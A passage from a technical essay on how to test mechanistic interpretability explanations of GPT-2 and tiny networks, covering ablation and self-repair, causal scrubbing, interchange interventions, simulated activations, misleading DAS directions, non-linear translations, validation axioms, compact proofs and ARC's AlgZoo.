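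Other self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This drop accurately measures what the model loses, but it doesn't measure the head's direct contribution of 1 or the neurons' subtraction of 0.7.

Self-repair is therefore a problem for all ablation of single nodes, including resampling. Searches for circuits can still succeed, however. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few nodes usually matter far more than the rest, so they may still rank highest even if their measured effect is much reduced. Nodes near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or left out. To reduce the problem, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation fixed, or changing only particular paths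 through the model. Ablating several nodes together can also reveal backups, as it did for the name movers.

### What happens inside the nodes that remain

None of these methods, including plain resampling, tests what the remaining nodes do, so the Mary-and-John circuit would still score 87% even if the descriptions of its heads were wrong.

Li and Janson suggest one way to use ablation to test a description of what a node does. Suppose someone claims that a node only sorts inputs into k classes. The researcher can learn k constants, replace the node's value on each input with whichever constant works best, and see whether the model still performs as well. If it doesn't, the node must carry more information than the class. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because choosing the best constant for each input with hindsight helps the model somewhat. Causal scrubbing uses descriptions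 more systematically, since the explanation determines which activations the researcher may swap.

### When zero and mean ablation are good enough

Despite these problems, zero and mean ablation have advantages. Zero ablation needs no reference distribution, and a mean needs only one pass over the data and can then be reused for every test. Running the model once with a resampled activation takes no more compute than running it with a mean, but the result depends on the draw, so a precise estimate takes more runs. A constant gives the same result every time, which helps considerably in a search that compares thousands of nodes or connections whose effects may differ only slightly.

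For some purposes, a constant is also the right replacement in principle. Someone who wants a smaller, faster model for one task can delete a component and permanently build its mean into the model, whereas inserting activations from random texts would be pointless. Zero ablation makes sense for someone who wants to know everything a model needs to produce a behaviour, including the constants.

It is reasonable to search with a method that takes little compute and then check the result with others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does a limited version of this, running its main experiments with zero ablation and repeating them with mean ablation. That can show whether a finding depends on the arbitrary choice of zero. But both methods replace activations with constants, so they can give the same wrong answer, as they do about p.

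## Which tests are strong enough?

Ablating everything outside a circuit doesn't test the descriptions of the nodes inside it. A stronger test has to use those descriptions to decide how to intervene on the nodes too. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions do this by swapping activations between inputs. A third kind of test replaces the activation with a value predicted from the description alone.

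### How causal scrubbing works

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2022) presents causal scrubbing as a way to test claims about what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. A precise claim of this kind implies that many activations are interchangeable. For example, if a head only detects whether a name has occurred twice, its activation on one text with a repeated name should work as well as its activation on any other text with a repeated name. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the claim permits, all in the same run, and measures how much worse the model performs.

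The researcher first draws the model as a graph of computations. This graph can split a head's output into several terms or merge many heads into one node, as long as it gives the same output as the model on every input in the dataset. The researcher then draws the explanation as a second graph, in which each node computes a stated property of the input, and matches each of its nodes to a different node in the first graph. The researcher is claiming that unmatched nodes in the first graph don't matter.

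The algorithm in *Causal scrubbing* works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a random reference input and start at the output node.
2. Look at each node that feeds into the current one. If it has a match in the explanation, randomly choose an input that agrees with the reference on the stated property. This becomes the reference for that node.
3. If it has no match, take its activation from a completely random input. All the unmatched nodes that feed into the same node share one random input.
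4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the nodes that feed into each matched node, until every path reaches the model's input.
5. Compute forwards from all these inputs to the output, and record the performance.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and compare the average performance with the original model's.

The recursion in step 4 makes the test strict. The algorithm recomputes a matched node's activation from inputs that have themselves gone through the same replacement, rather than copying the activation from another run. It also follows each path separately, so if two later heads read from one earlier head, they may get versions of its output from different texts.

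The test only checks whether inputs with the same value of a property can replace one another. It doesn't require the researcher to say how an activation encodes that property.

### A wrong description that ablation misses

Suppose the input consists of three independent random bits, and someone claims that a node computes x1 XOR x2, which is 1 if the first two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The node actually computes

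a = (x1 XOR x2) + 0.5 × x3

and the model outputs a. If the researcher ablates every other node, this one still receives the real x3, so the output doesn't change and the error is zero.

Now take (1, 0, 1) as the reference input for causal scrubbing. Its XOR is 1 and the model's output is 1.5. The replacement can come from any of the four inputs whose XOR is 1:

| Replacement input | Output | Squared error |
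|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1.5 | 0 |

The mean squared error is 0.125 for every reference input, because the replacement has the wrong x3 half the time. Continuing the recursion doesn't change the result. If the replacement is (0, 1, 0), the algorithm takes x1 from an input where x1 is 0, x2 from an input where x2 is 1, and x3 from an unrelated input, so x3 is still random.

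We can reduce the error to zero either by adding x3, which corrects the description, or by making the description so vague that it permits hardly any swaps. For example, it could claim only that the node carries its own exact activation. A good scrubbing score therefore means little unless we also know how specific the explanation was.

The result also depends on the metric. The 0.125 measures the difference from the model's own output. If the researcher instead used the average loss against a correct answer of x1 XOR x2, the loss would be 0.125 both before and after scrubbing, so the wrong description would pass. Redwood's researchers normally compare average losses because an explanation of why a model performs well shouldn't have to account for noise in its outputs. But someone who wants to explain everything GPT-2 computes would have to account for effects like that of x3, and should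 compare the outputs on each input.

### Brackets and induction heads

Redwood's researchers first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They already had an explanation from earlier work. Two heads check that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. A third head checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero.

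*Causal scrubbing* gives these scores, where 100% is the loss of the intact model and 0% is the loss when its outputs are randomly paired with the labels:

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check, plus how the first two get their information | 88% |
| What the three heads check, plus how the third gets its information | 84% |
| All of these together | 72% |

The scores fell as the claims became more specific. A single output in the last test could combine activations from 51 different inputs.

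The 72% overstates how good the explanation is because the baseline is so poor. The intact model is very confident, so pairing its outputs with the wrong labels gives a baseline loss of 4.30. The full explanation has a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 a model would get by ignoring the brackets and always giving a 26% probability of "balanced", the true proportion in the data. The explanation still captures something, since the scrubbed model classified 82% of sequences correctly and always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%.

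The test could detect fairly small mistakes in a description. When the researchers claimed only that the first two heads compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, the explanation recovered 88%. Adding the check for an opening bracket at the start raised this to 93%. But they had found that check by other means, and they wouldn't have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing.

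The second case was a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Its induction heads complete "Mrs. Durs" with "ley" if "Dursley" appeared earlier. In the usual account, an induction head's query comes from the current token ("urs") and its value comes from the token it copies ("ley"). Its key comes from a previous token head, which marks each token with the one before it. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on predictions where the current token is one for which induction often helps. Replacing the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the scores below are shares of that 0.053 increase.

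| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treat three of these as attending only to the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

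So the usual account misses a lot, especially about the query. For example, it leaves out that the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match.

In every row, the score for all three together is within two percentage points of the product of the separate scores. For the usual account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. The errors in fairly good partial explanations compounded here, though the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

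The researchers preferred the last version to the one that scored 91%, because heads left unscrubbed don't have to be explained. Even that version wasn't fully specific, and it covered two heads in a model far simpler than GPT-2 small.

### Scrubbing the Mary-and-John circuit

Alexandre Variengien, one of the researchers who found the Mary-and-John circuit, later applied causal scrubbing to it at Redwood. He used a second prompt from the same template, with different names, to replace activations on every path outside the circuit. He tested two versions of the explanation:

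- The first left all the MLPs free to pass on information, and specified which heads matter, at which token positions, and whether through their queries, keys or values. It kept 50% of the logit difference.
- The second also limited how the heads connect. Inside the circuit, only direct effects of one head on another counted, though the paths from the embeddings to the earliest heads stayed open. It kept 22%.

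The standard deviation was 57 percentage points in the first test and 64 in the second. With 100 samples, the averages should be accurate to within about 6 points, so the spread mostly reflects differences between prompts. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model would rank the wrong name above the right one on about a fifth of the prompts in the first test and over a third in the second. The intact model does so on less than 1%. Variengien suspects that different names trigger different structures inside GPT-2.

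He gives two likely reasons why 50% is so far below the original 87%: resampling did more damage than mean ablation, and scrubbing selects paths, whereas the original test selected nodes. In the original test, a name mover at "to" could directly read the correct output of an induction head at the second "John", even though the proposed circuit has no such connection. Scrubbing replaces what travels along that path.

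The test was still lenient in two ways. First, the replacement prompts also contained a repeated name, probably in the same position, so paths outside the circuit could still supply that information. Second, neither version used the descriptions of the heads: the circuit always ran on the correct input, with no swaps based on claims such as "this head carries the position of the repeated name". A version that included such claims would have permitted more swaps and probably scored lower.

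Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but that the scores weren't low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. He thinks that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 does the task, but that many more paths matter and nobody has a short description of them. This seems right to me, so the circuit is a useful summary but not a nearly complete explanation.

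It is less clear what score would be good enough. Buck Shlegeris, who co-invented causal scrubbing, said in a comment on *Causal scrubbing* that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the numbers. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. But the scores were lower, and he couldn't tell whether an explanation was mostly right with minor omissions or too incomplete to be useful. He proposed using the scores to search for explanations, then judging the explanations by whether they help with some other task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. He still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone has explained.

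### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave performance unchanged. Researchers at Stanford had already developed a test that also makes swaps that should change the output, and checks that it changes in the right way. They call the swaps interchange interventions and the underlying theory causal abstraction. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the approach to 2020 work on how transformers judge whether one sentence follows from another when negation is involved. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) generalises the theory and proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

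The simplest version uses two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the model on the source and record the activation of one node.
2. Run the model on the base, but insert the recorded activation.
3. Do the same in the explanation: compute its answer for the base, but give the matching variable the value it has for the source.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

One example uses the node that supposedly computes x1 XOR x2, with (1, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 1, 1) as the source. The source's XOR is 0, so the explanation's output changes from 1 to 0, but the model's output changes from 1 to 0.5 because the node also carries half of x3. Over random pairs, the mean squared error is again 0.125, but here it is measured against the explanation's output instead of the model's original output.

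Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can also disagree. Suppose nodes r and s always carry the same sign, +1 or −1, and the model outputs s and ignores r. A proposed explanation is that the model outputs the average of r and s. Causal scrubbing replaces r and s with values that have the same sign as each other, so the output still matches the average and the explanation passes. An interchange intervention can insert the opposite sign at r alone. If the explanation were right, the output would then be 0, but the model still outputs s, so the explanation fails. A researcher who relied on scrubbing could find the mistake by testing a second explanation that leaves out r and seeing that it scores just as well.

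However, a swap that should change the output may create a combination of activations that never normally occurs in the model. When asked about such swaps under *Causal scrubbing*, one of its authors said that they might be a good idea but could make a correct explanation fail. Scrubbing doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since it combines activations from many texts, but its replacements at least match on the properties that are supposed to matter.

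Another commenter there compared the methods in detail:

| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | Only between values that should be equivalent | Also between values that should differ |
| Compares the model's output with | Its normal performance | The explanation's output |
| Number of swaps at once | As many as the explanation permits | One in early work, several in later work |
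| Treats each path separately | Yes | No |

The early Stanford papers also scored an explanation by the largest set of inputs on which it was perfect, whereas scrubbing uses an average over all inputs. The commenter knew of cases where the two methods disagree, but thought they might accept and reject mostly the same explanations in practice.

In both methods, the researcher has to propose which part of the model matches each part of the explanation. Stanford AI Lab points out that a wrong guess can make the researcher miss a structure that is there. This is a serious problem in a model with superposition, where the right part could be any direction in activation space. Even if the researcher knew that a variable was stored in exactly two of GPT-2 small's neurons, there would be 679 million possible pairs.

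### Predicting activations from a description

Swapping tests need properties that a program can calculate for every input, such as the sign of a number or the position of a name. Most feature descriptions are in ordinary language, such as "mentions of royalty". Testing these requires simulated activations, as in Gao's feature-quality metric. A person or another model predicts the activations from the description, and the researcher puts the predictions into the model being studied.

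The best-known work of this kind is OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. One language model writes a short description of a neuron from the texts that activate it most, and another uses that description to predict the neuron's activations on further text (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024).

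The strongest score in this work is the ablation score:

score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations / change in output with the neuron's mean activation)

Both changes measure how far apart two probability distributions are, on average. If the predictions change the output by 0.02 and the mean changes it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. A description scores zero if its predictions are no better than the mean.

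This score takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation between the predicted and real activations instead. They found it a reasonable substitute, but it is a weaker test. Predictions that are exactly ten times the real activations correlate perfectly with them, but could still make the model perform much worse if inserted into it.

Most descriptions did badly even on the weaker test. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were generally lower in later layers and in larger models. In one layer, the average score on a mixture of highly activating and random texts was 0.147 for neurons and 0.718 for directions that the researchers had optimised to be easy to explain. This is some evidence that using neurons as the units was a large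 part of the problem, although optimising a direction for the score also makes the score less informative.

A correlation can't show whether the model uses the information a neuron carries. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) stresses this distinction and tests OpenAI's neuron descriptions, finding high error rates and little or no causal effect.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, put the predictions back into the model, and did so for a whole layer at once. They used Pythia 160M, an open model not much larger than GPT-2 small:

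1. They replaced the MLP in the sixth layer with a transcoder that has 32,768 features, of which exactly 32 are active at each token.
2. They generated a one-sentence description of every feature, with a pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).
3. For the last token of each of 10,000 texts, they asked Llama 3 8B to rate from zero to ten how active each feature should be, given only its description and the text.
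4. They rescaled the ratings so that each feature had roughly its normal distribution of activations, kept the 32 highest, and inserted them into the model.

Inserting the predictions raised the loss to about the level Pythia had reached after 10–15% of its training. Setting the MLP's output to zero had a similar effect, so the predictions were hardly better than removing the MLP. The transcoder caused some of this increase, since even with its real activations the loss was about what Pythia had after 25% of its training. An autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results.

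The main problem was that the descriptions were too broad. Each token has over 32,000 inactive features, so descriptions that correctly identify 99% of inactive cases would still produce more than 300 false activations per token, ten times the number of real ones. To have no more false activations than real ones, the descriptions would need to be right about 99.9% of the time on inactive cases. The actual figure was around 80%, which implies about 6,500 false activations per token. Rescaling removed most of these, but also many correct ones. Without rescaling, the model did about as badly as one that had barely begun training.

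The rescaling was imperfect because Paulo and Belrose had only 10,000 predictions per feature to estimate it from. The result was more encouraging when they matched the distribution of activations on the test texts themselves, which did better than zeroing the MLP. They expect that more predictions would give the same improvement without using the test texts, but they didn't have the resources to check.

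This experiment gives an example of a score of zero like the one Gao describes. If loss recovered is measured against removing the MLP, the descriptions of that layer recovered almost nothing. Replacing only the features with the best descriptions did less damage than replacing the same number at random. But when Paulo and Belrose left out the rescaling, replacing even 20% of the features hurt performance.

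### What the tests cost on GPT-2 small

The cost depends much more on how much of the model the explanation covers than on the size of GPT-2 small.

| Test | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Scrubbing the Mary-and-John circuit | Two prompts for each trial |
| Scrubbing every head and MLP, with all paths separate | About 10¹⁷ paths for each trial |
| One interchange intervention | Two runs of the model, plus the search for the right node |
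| Simulating every neuron on a text of 1,024 tokens | 38 million predictions |
| Simulating 24,576 features per layer on the same text | 302 million predictions |

The number of paths grows fast because every head and MLP can take input from all the earlier ones. At each layer, a path can skip attention or pass through one of twelve heads, and then skip the MLP or pass through it. This gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer, or 26¹² ≈ 10¹⁷ paths through twelve layers. Splitting heads into queries, keys and values, or treating token positions separately, would increase the number further. In the comments on *Causal scrubbing*, Redwood's researchers confirm that the computation required can grow exponentially, and mention several attempts to fix this. Researchers can limit the computation by using the same replacement input for many paths, as Redwood did for induction heads, but this makes the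 test less strict.

Scrubbing also needs enough data to find matching inputs. If a node carries 30 independent yes-or-no properties, each true half the time, only about one input in a billion agrees with the reference on all of them. If the reference is the only match, the algorithm replaces the activation with itself and tests nothing. Continuous properties have the same problem, because two inputs rarely have exactly equal values. Redwood's researchers have tried a version that allows swaps between similar values, but say it still has conceptual problems.

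Simulation works without matching inputs but requires a separate prediction for every feature at every token. Paulo and Belrose needed 327 million predictions for one layer, even though they simulated only the last token of each text. At 1,000 predictions a second, simulating all the features in the last row of the table would take three and a half days for a single text and almost a century for 10,000 texts.

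Human judges would be slower still, although they can check a small sample of inputs for each unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) budgets about $2.20 for each description of a neuron in a vision model, with three raters and 180 inputs per neuron. At that price, checking one description for each neuron in GPT-2 small would cost about $81,000, and doing the same for the 294,912 features would cost about $650,000. A large project could afford either. But 180 inputs are far too few to establish the 99.9% accuracy on inactive features that Paulo and Belrose's experiment would have required, and the raters' judgements wouldn't show what happens when someone puts the predictions into the model.

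Much of the compute used in simulation goes to running a large language model to interpret each description. Atkinson and Feucht discuss the alternative of writing descriptions in a more precise language, such as a programming language. A short program could predict a feature's activation on millions of tokens with little compute, and two people who ran it would get the same predictions. Such a program would be harder to write for a feature like "mentions of royalty" than for one that detects repeated tokens.

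## Can a wrong explanation still pass?

An explanation that fails causal scrubbing or an interchange test usually has something wrong with it, but wrong explanations can pass too. Networks with two or three hidden units are enough to show how this happens.

### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing usually compares average losses, so a mistake that raises the loss can hide one that lowers it. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The right answer is x1 + x2 + x3, but the model has learned x1 − x2 + x3. Someone claims that the model uses only x3, so the test takes x1 and x2 from another input.

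| Replaced | Mean squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 100% |
| x1 | 6 | 0% |
| x2 | 2 | 200% |
| x1 and x2 | 4 | 100% |
| All three | 6 | 0% |

Replacing x1 removes something helpful and replacing x2 removes something harmful, so the effects cancel and the wrong claim gets a perfect score. The researcher would notice the mistake by testing x1 and x2 separately, or by comparing the scrubbed output with the model's own output on each input. The average squared difference between the two outputs is 4, but it would be zero if the claim were true.

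However, comparing outputs doesn't catch every cancellation. Two nodes can cancel exactly, like the subcomponents in the discussion of parameter decomposition, where one added 5 to a logit and the other subtracted 5. If both nodes feed into the same place, causal scrubbing gives them the same random input, so they still cancel, and the claim that neither node does anything passes the test.

### Waking an unused pathway

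Interchange interventions need a location in the model for each variable in the explanation. Researchers often find one with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust a direction in activation space until swapping activations along it changes the model's output as the explanation predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a swap can work along a direction the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example has one input x and three hidden units:

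h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × h2 + h3

The output is always x, and only unit h3 passes x to the output. Unit h1 varies with the input, but no later computation uses it, and h2 could affect the output but is always zero.

If we run the network on x = 1 and swap in the value from x = 5 along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, we add 2 to each of those units. Then h becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as we'd expect if this direction carried the input. In fact, the information about x = 5 came from h1 and reached the output through h2.

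This can happen in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the order of the two names in the Mary-and-John task. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found contributes very little, and the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

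| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, calling a direction "disconnected" means only that the name movers' queries can't read it, because some later part of the model can read every direction there.

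In the MLP, swapping one direction had a large effect, but swapping all the neurons slightly helped the model give the right name. The test used different names and templates from the training sentences, so DAS hadn't just memorised them. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream held up much better, and the S-inhibition heads also write to it, as the circuit predicts.

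Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction, which can't affect the output, can make a good direction look bad. Their example is h3 in the three-unit network. When they remove its disconnected part and swap 5 into 1 along the rest, they get 1.8 instead of 5.

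I don't think this example works. The 1.8 comes from leaving the remaining piece of the direction shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales this piece to length 1, and they expect rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but with rescaling the output is 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 in the same test, because only one direction in this small network affects the output. So the example can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. The test is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, whose output has 768 dimensions.

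Wu and colleagues also point out that the swap in the MLP made GPT-2 choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as finding nothing. They warn that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when the probabilities barely change. For example, it halves if the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 is confident on these sentences, so a 46.7% fall takes the right name from about 35 times as probable as the wrong one to less than seven times as probable. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since three components with the same effect would change the answer.

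Makelov and colleagues had also made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, using a direction trained on a single pair of facts. Another of the reply's objections is that such a direction may represent nothing more general than the other fact's answer, and this seems right to me.

The two groups agree on some points. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on GPT-2, they also got about 4% in the MLP, compared with 70% in the residual stream, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their three-unit network are somewhat artificial, because rotating the hidden units can make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal.

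A successful swap shows that a direction can control the output. To claim that the model uses this direction when nobody intervenes, a researcher also needs to show that earlier parts write to it and later parts read from it.

### Many explanations for one network

Several explanations can also fit a network equally well. Here is a network that computes XOR:

a = x1 + x2

b = ReLU(3 − 2 × x1 − 2 × x2)

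output = 6 − 3a − 2b

| Input | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

To describe a and b as logic gates, we have to choose the value at which each counts as "on". If each counts as on at 1 or above, a means "at least one bit is 1", b means "not both bits are 1", and the output is 1 when both are on. If a counts as on only at 2 and b only at 3, a means "both bits are 1", b means "neither bit is 1", and the output is 1 when both are off. Both accounts match every activation in the table.

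An interchange intervention can rule out the first account. If we run the network on (0, 1) but set *a* to its value on (1, 1), the first account predicts no change, since both inputs contain at least one 1. The output actually falls from 1 to −2. The second account correctly predicts the result of every swap of this kind, as long as we treat any output above 0.5 as 1.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how common such ambiguity is. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and searched it in two ways:

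- Circuit first. They tried every sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistently. There were 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
- Algorithm first. They took two of the 56 formulas for XOR that they considered and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each formula.

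The 159 explanations are more worrying because they passed the stronger test. The circuit search only deleted components and checked that the remaining activations were consistent with the gates. My first account of a and b also passes that test.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number grew from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. But networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, at least up to four gates. GPT-2 is far larger than these networks but has also learned far more, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

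If we only want to predict and control a model, any explanation that lets us do so reliably may be enough. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make the same predictions. But a researcher who claims to have found *the* algorithm needs more than a perfect score. They would have to look for rival explanations and find an intervention for which those explanations predict different results. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't settle which one was right in these experiments.

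### When the translation does the work

DAS normally searches only for linear subspaces, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function to translate between the model's activations and the explanation's variables. The translation can then do the computation that the explanation attributes to the model.

Suppose an early layer only copies x1 and x2, and later layers compute their XOR. Someone claims that the early layer has already computed it. They translate the layer's two numbers into the pair (x1 XOR x2, x1). The translation is reversible because x2 can be recovered from the pair. On the input (0, 1), the pair is (1, 0). If we swap in an XOR of 0 from another input, the pair becomes (0, 0), which translates back to x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. The later layers then output 0. Every swap gives the output the claim predicts, so the false claim scores 100%.

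Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is possible in general. With an unrestricted translation, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, given a few assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some activation would produce any given output.
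- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, the translation can identify the input from the activation and calculate whatever value is required by the explanation. After a swap, it produces an activation that makes the network output the predicted answer.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including models that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a version of the Mary-and-John task, using an explanation with one variable for the order of the names. With a reversible neural network as the translation, they got 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer translation scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. Linear translations came close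 to that score only once the model had finished training, and before then they roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

The learned translation failed when the test used names that hadn't appeared in its training data. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, though it doesn't tell us how complex a translation we should allow. Another safeguard is to allow only linear translations, but this assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, and a correct explanation could fail if it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to make this trade-off. I think a full explanation should at least include the translation and count its length, since otherwise an explanation can seem short while relying on a very long translation.

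### Checking every step

One remedy is to check the intermediate steps as well as the output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, split the model and the explanation into the same number of steps. They also require two translations at each step: one reads the explanation's symbols from the model's activations, and the other turns symbols back into activations. The explanation then has to satisfy four axioms:

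| | Compare the internal symbols | Compare the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one step | Axiom 2 | Axiom 4 |
| Replace every step up to this one | Axiom 1 | Axiom 3 |

The two sides of each comparison have to agree with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a chosen distribution. The researcher estimates ε by counting disagreements on a test set and calculating a confidence interval.

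The axioms that cover several steps together matter because errors can build up. If each of twelve steps disagrees with the model on 2% of inputs, Axiom 2 holds with ε = 0.02, but the twelve steps together could disagree with the model on as many as 24%. The study of modular addition that found the Fourier-based method gave evidence similar to what Axioms 2 and 4 require, but not to what Axioms 1 and 3 require. Causal scrubbing and interchange accuracy compare outputs, so they don't directly check the internal symbols.

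Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to that modular addition model and to a new two-block transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x0 or not x1", and up to five variables. According to their explanation, the first block sorts the formula into clauses and the second tries different assignments of true and false to the variables (at most 32 are possible). Attention patterns weren't enough to explain the second block, so they fitted decision trees to it. They report that the explanations of both models satisfy the axioms.

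They consider the four axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. If the translations can be arbitrarily complex, a wrong explanation can pass. Suppose we explain the model as having the answer after its first step and only copying it from then on. One translation could work out the answer from the activations at each step, and the other could look up an activation that leads to that answer. This explanation satisfies all four axioms with no errors, even if the model computes the answer in its last layer.

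The axioms also require discrete symbols and outputs. For GPT-2, we could use them to compare the most likely next token, but not the full set of probabilities that determines the loss.

### Proving a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) use an explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some figure. They judge the explanation by how close that figure is to the true accuracy and by how short the proof is. Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy without an explanation, but this is the longest proof. GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion possible inputs of two tokens and about 10⁴⁷ of ten. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof by showing that the model works on large groups of inputs for the same reason.

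A lucky sample or errors that happen to cancel can't make a valid proof give a false guarantee. If the explanation is wrong or leaves something out, the proof has to allow for the worst case, so the guarantee is weaker or the proof is longer. But the proof only establishes the model's performance, and other explanations might support a similar guarantee.

Gross and colleagues tried this kind of proof on small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. The main obstacle was that the models deviated from the explanation in many small ways with no obvious pattern. A proof has to bound all of these deviations, and the bounds add up. The problem would presumably be much worse for GPT-2.

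### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, asks for an estimate instead of a proof. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that perform simple algorithmic tasks. To explain one of them, a researcher has to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on random examples and counting the errors. ARC judges the estimate in two ways:

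- Error for a given amount of compute. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling that uses the same compute.
- Surprise accounting. The researcher adds up, in bits, how many coincidences the explanation relies on and how surprising the model's accuracy still is. ARC calls an explanation full if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model.

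ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time:

new state = ReLU(W × old state + w × next number)

After the last number, another matrix turns the state into a score for each position.

| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Yes |
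| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

In the smallest network, the difference between the two scores is a × x0 − b × x1, where a and b are positive and their values depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, the relative size of a and b guarantees the right answer. In the other two, a and b are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, which leaves an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate as well by sampling would take tens of thousands of examples.

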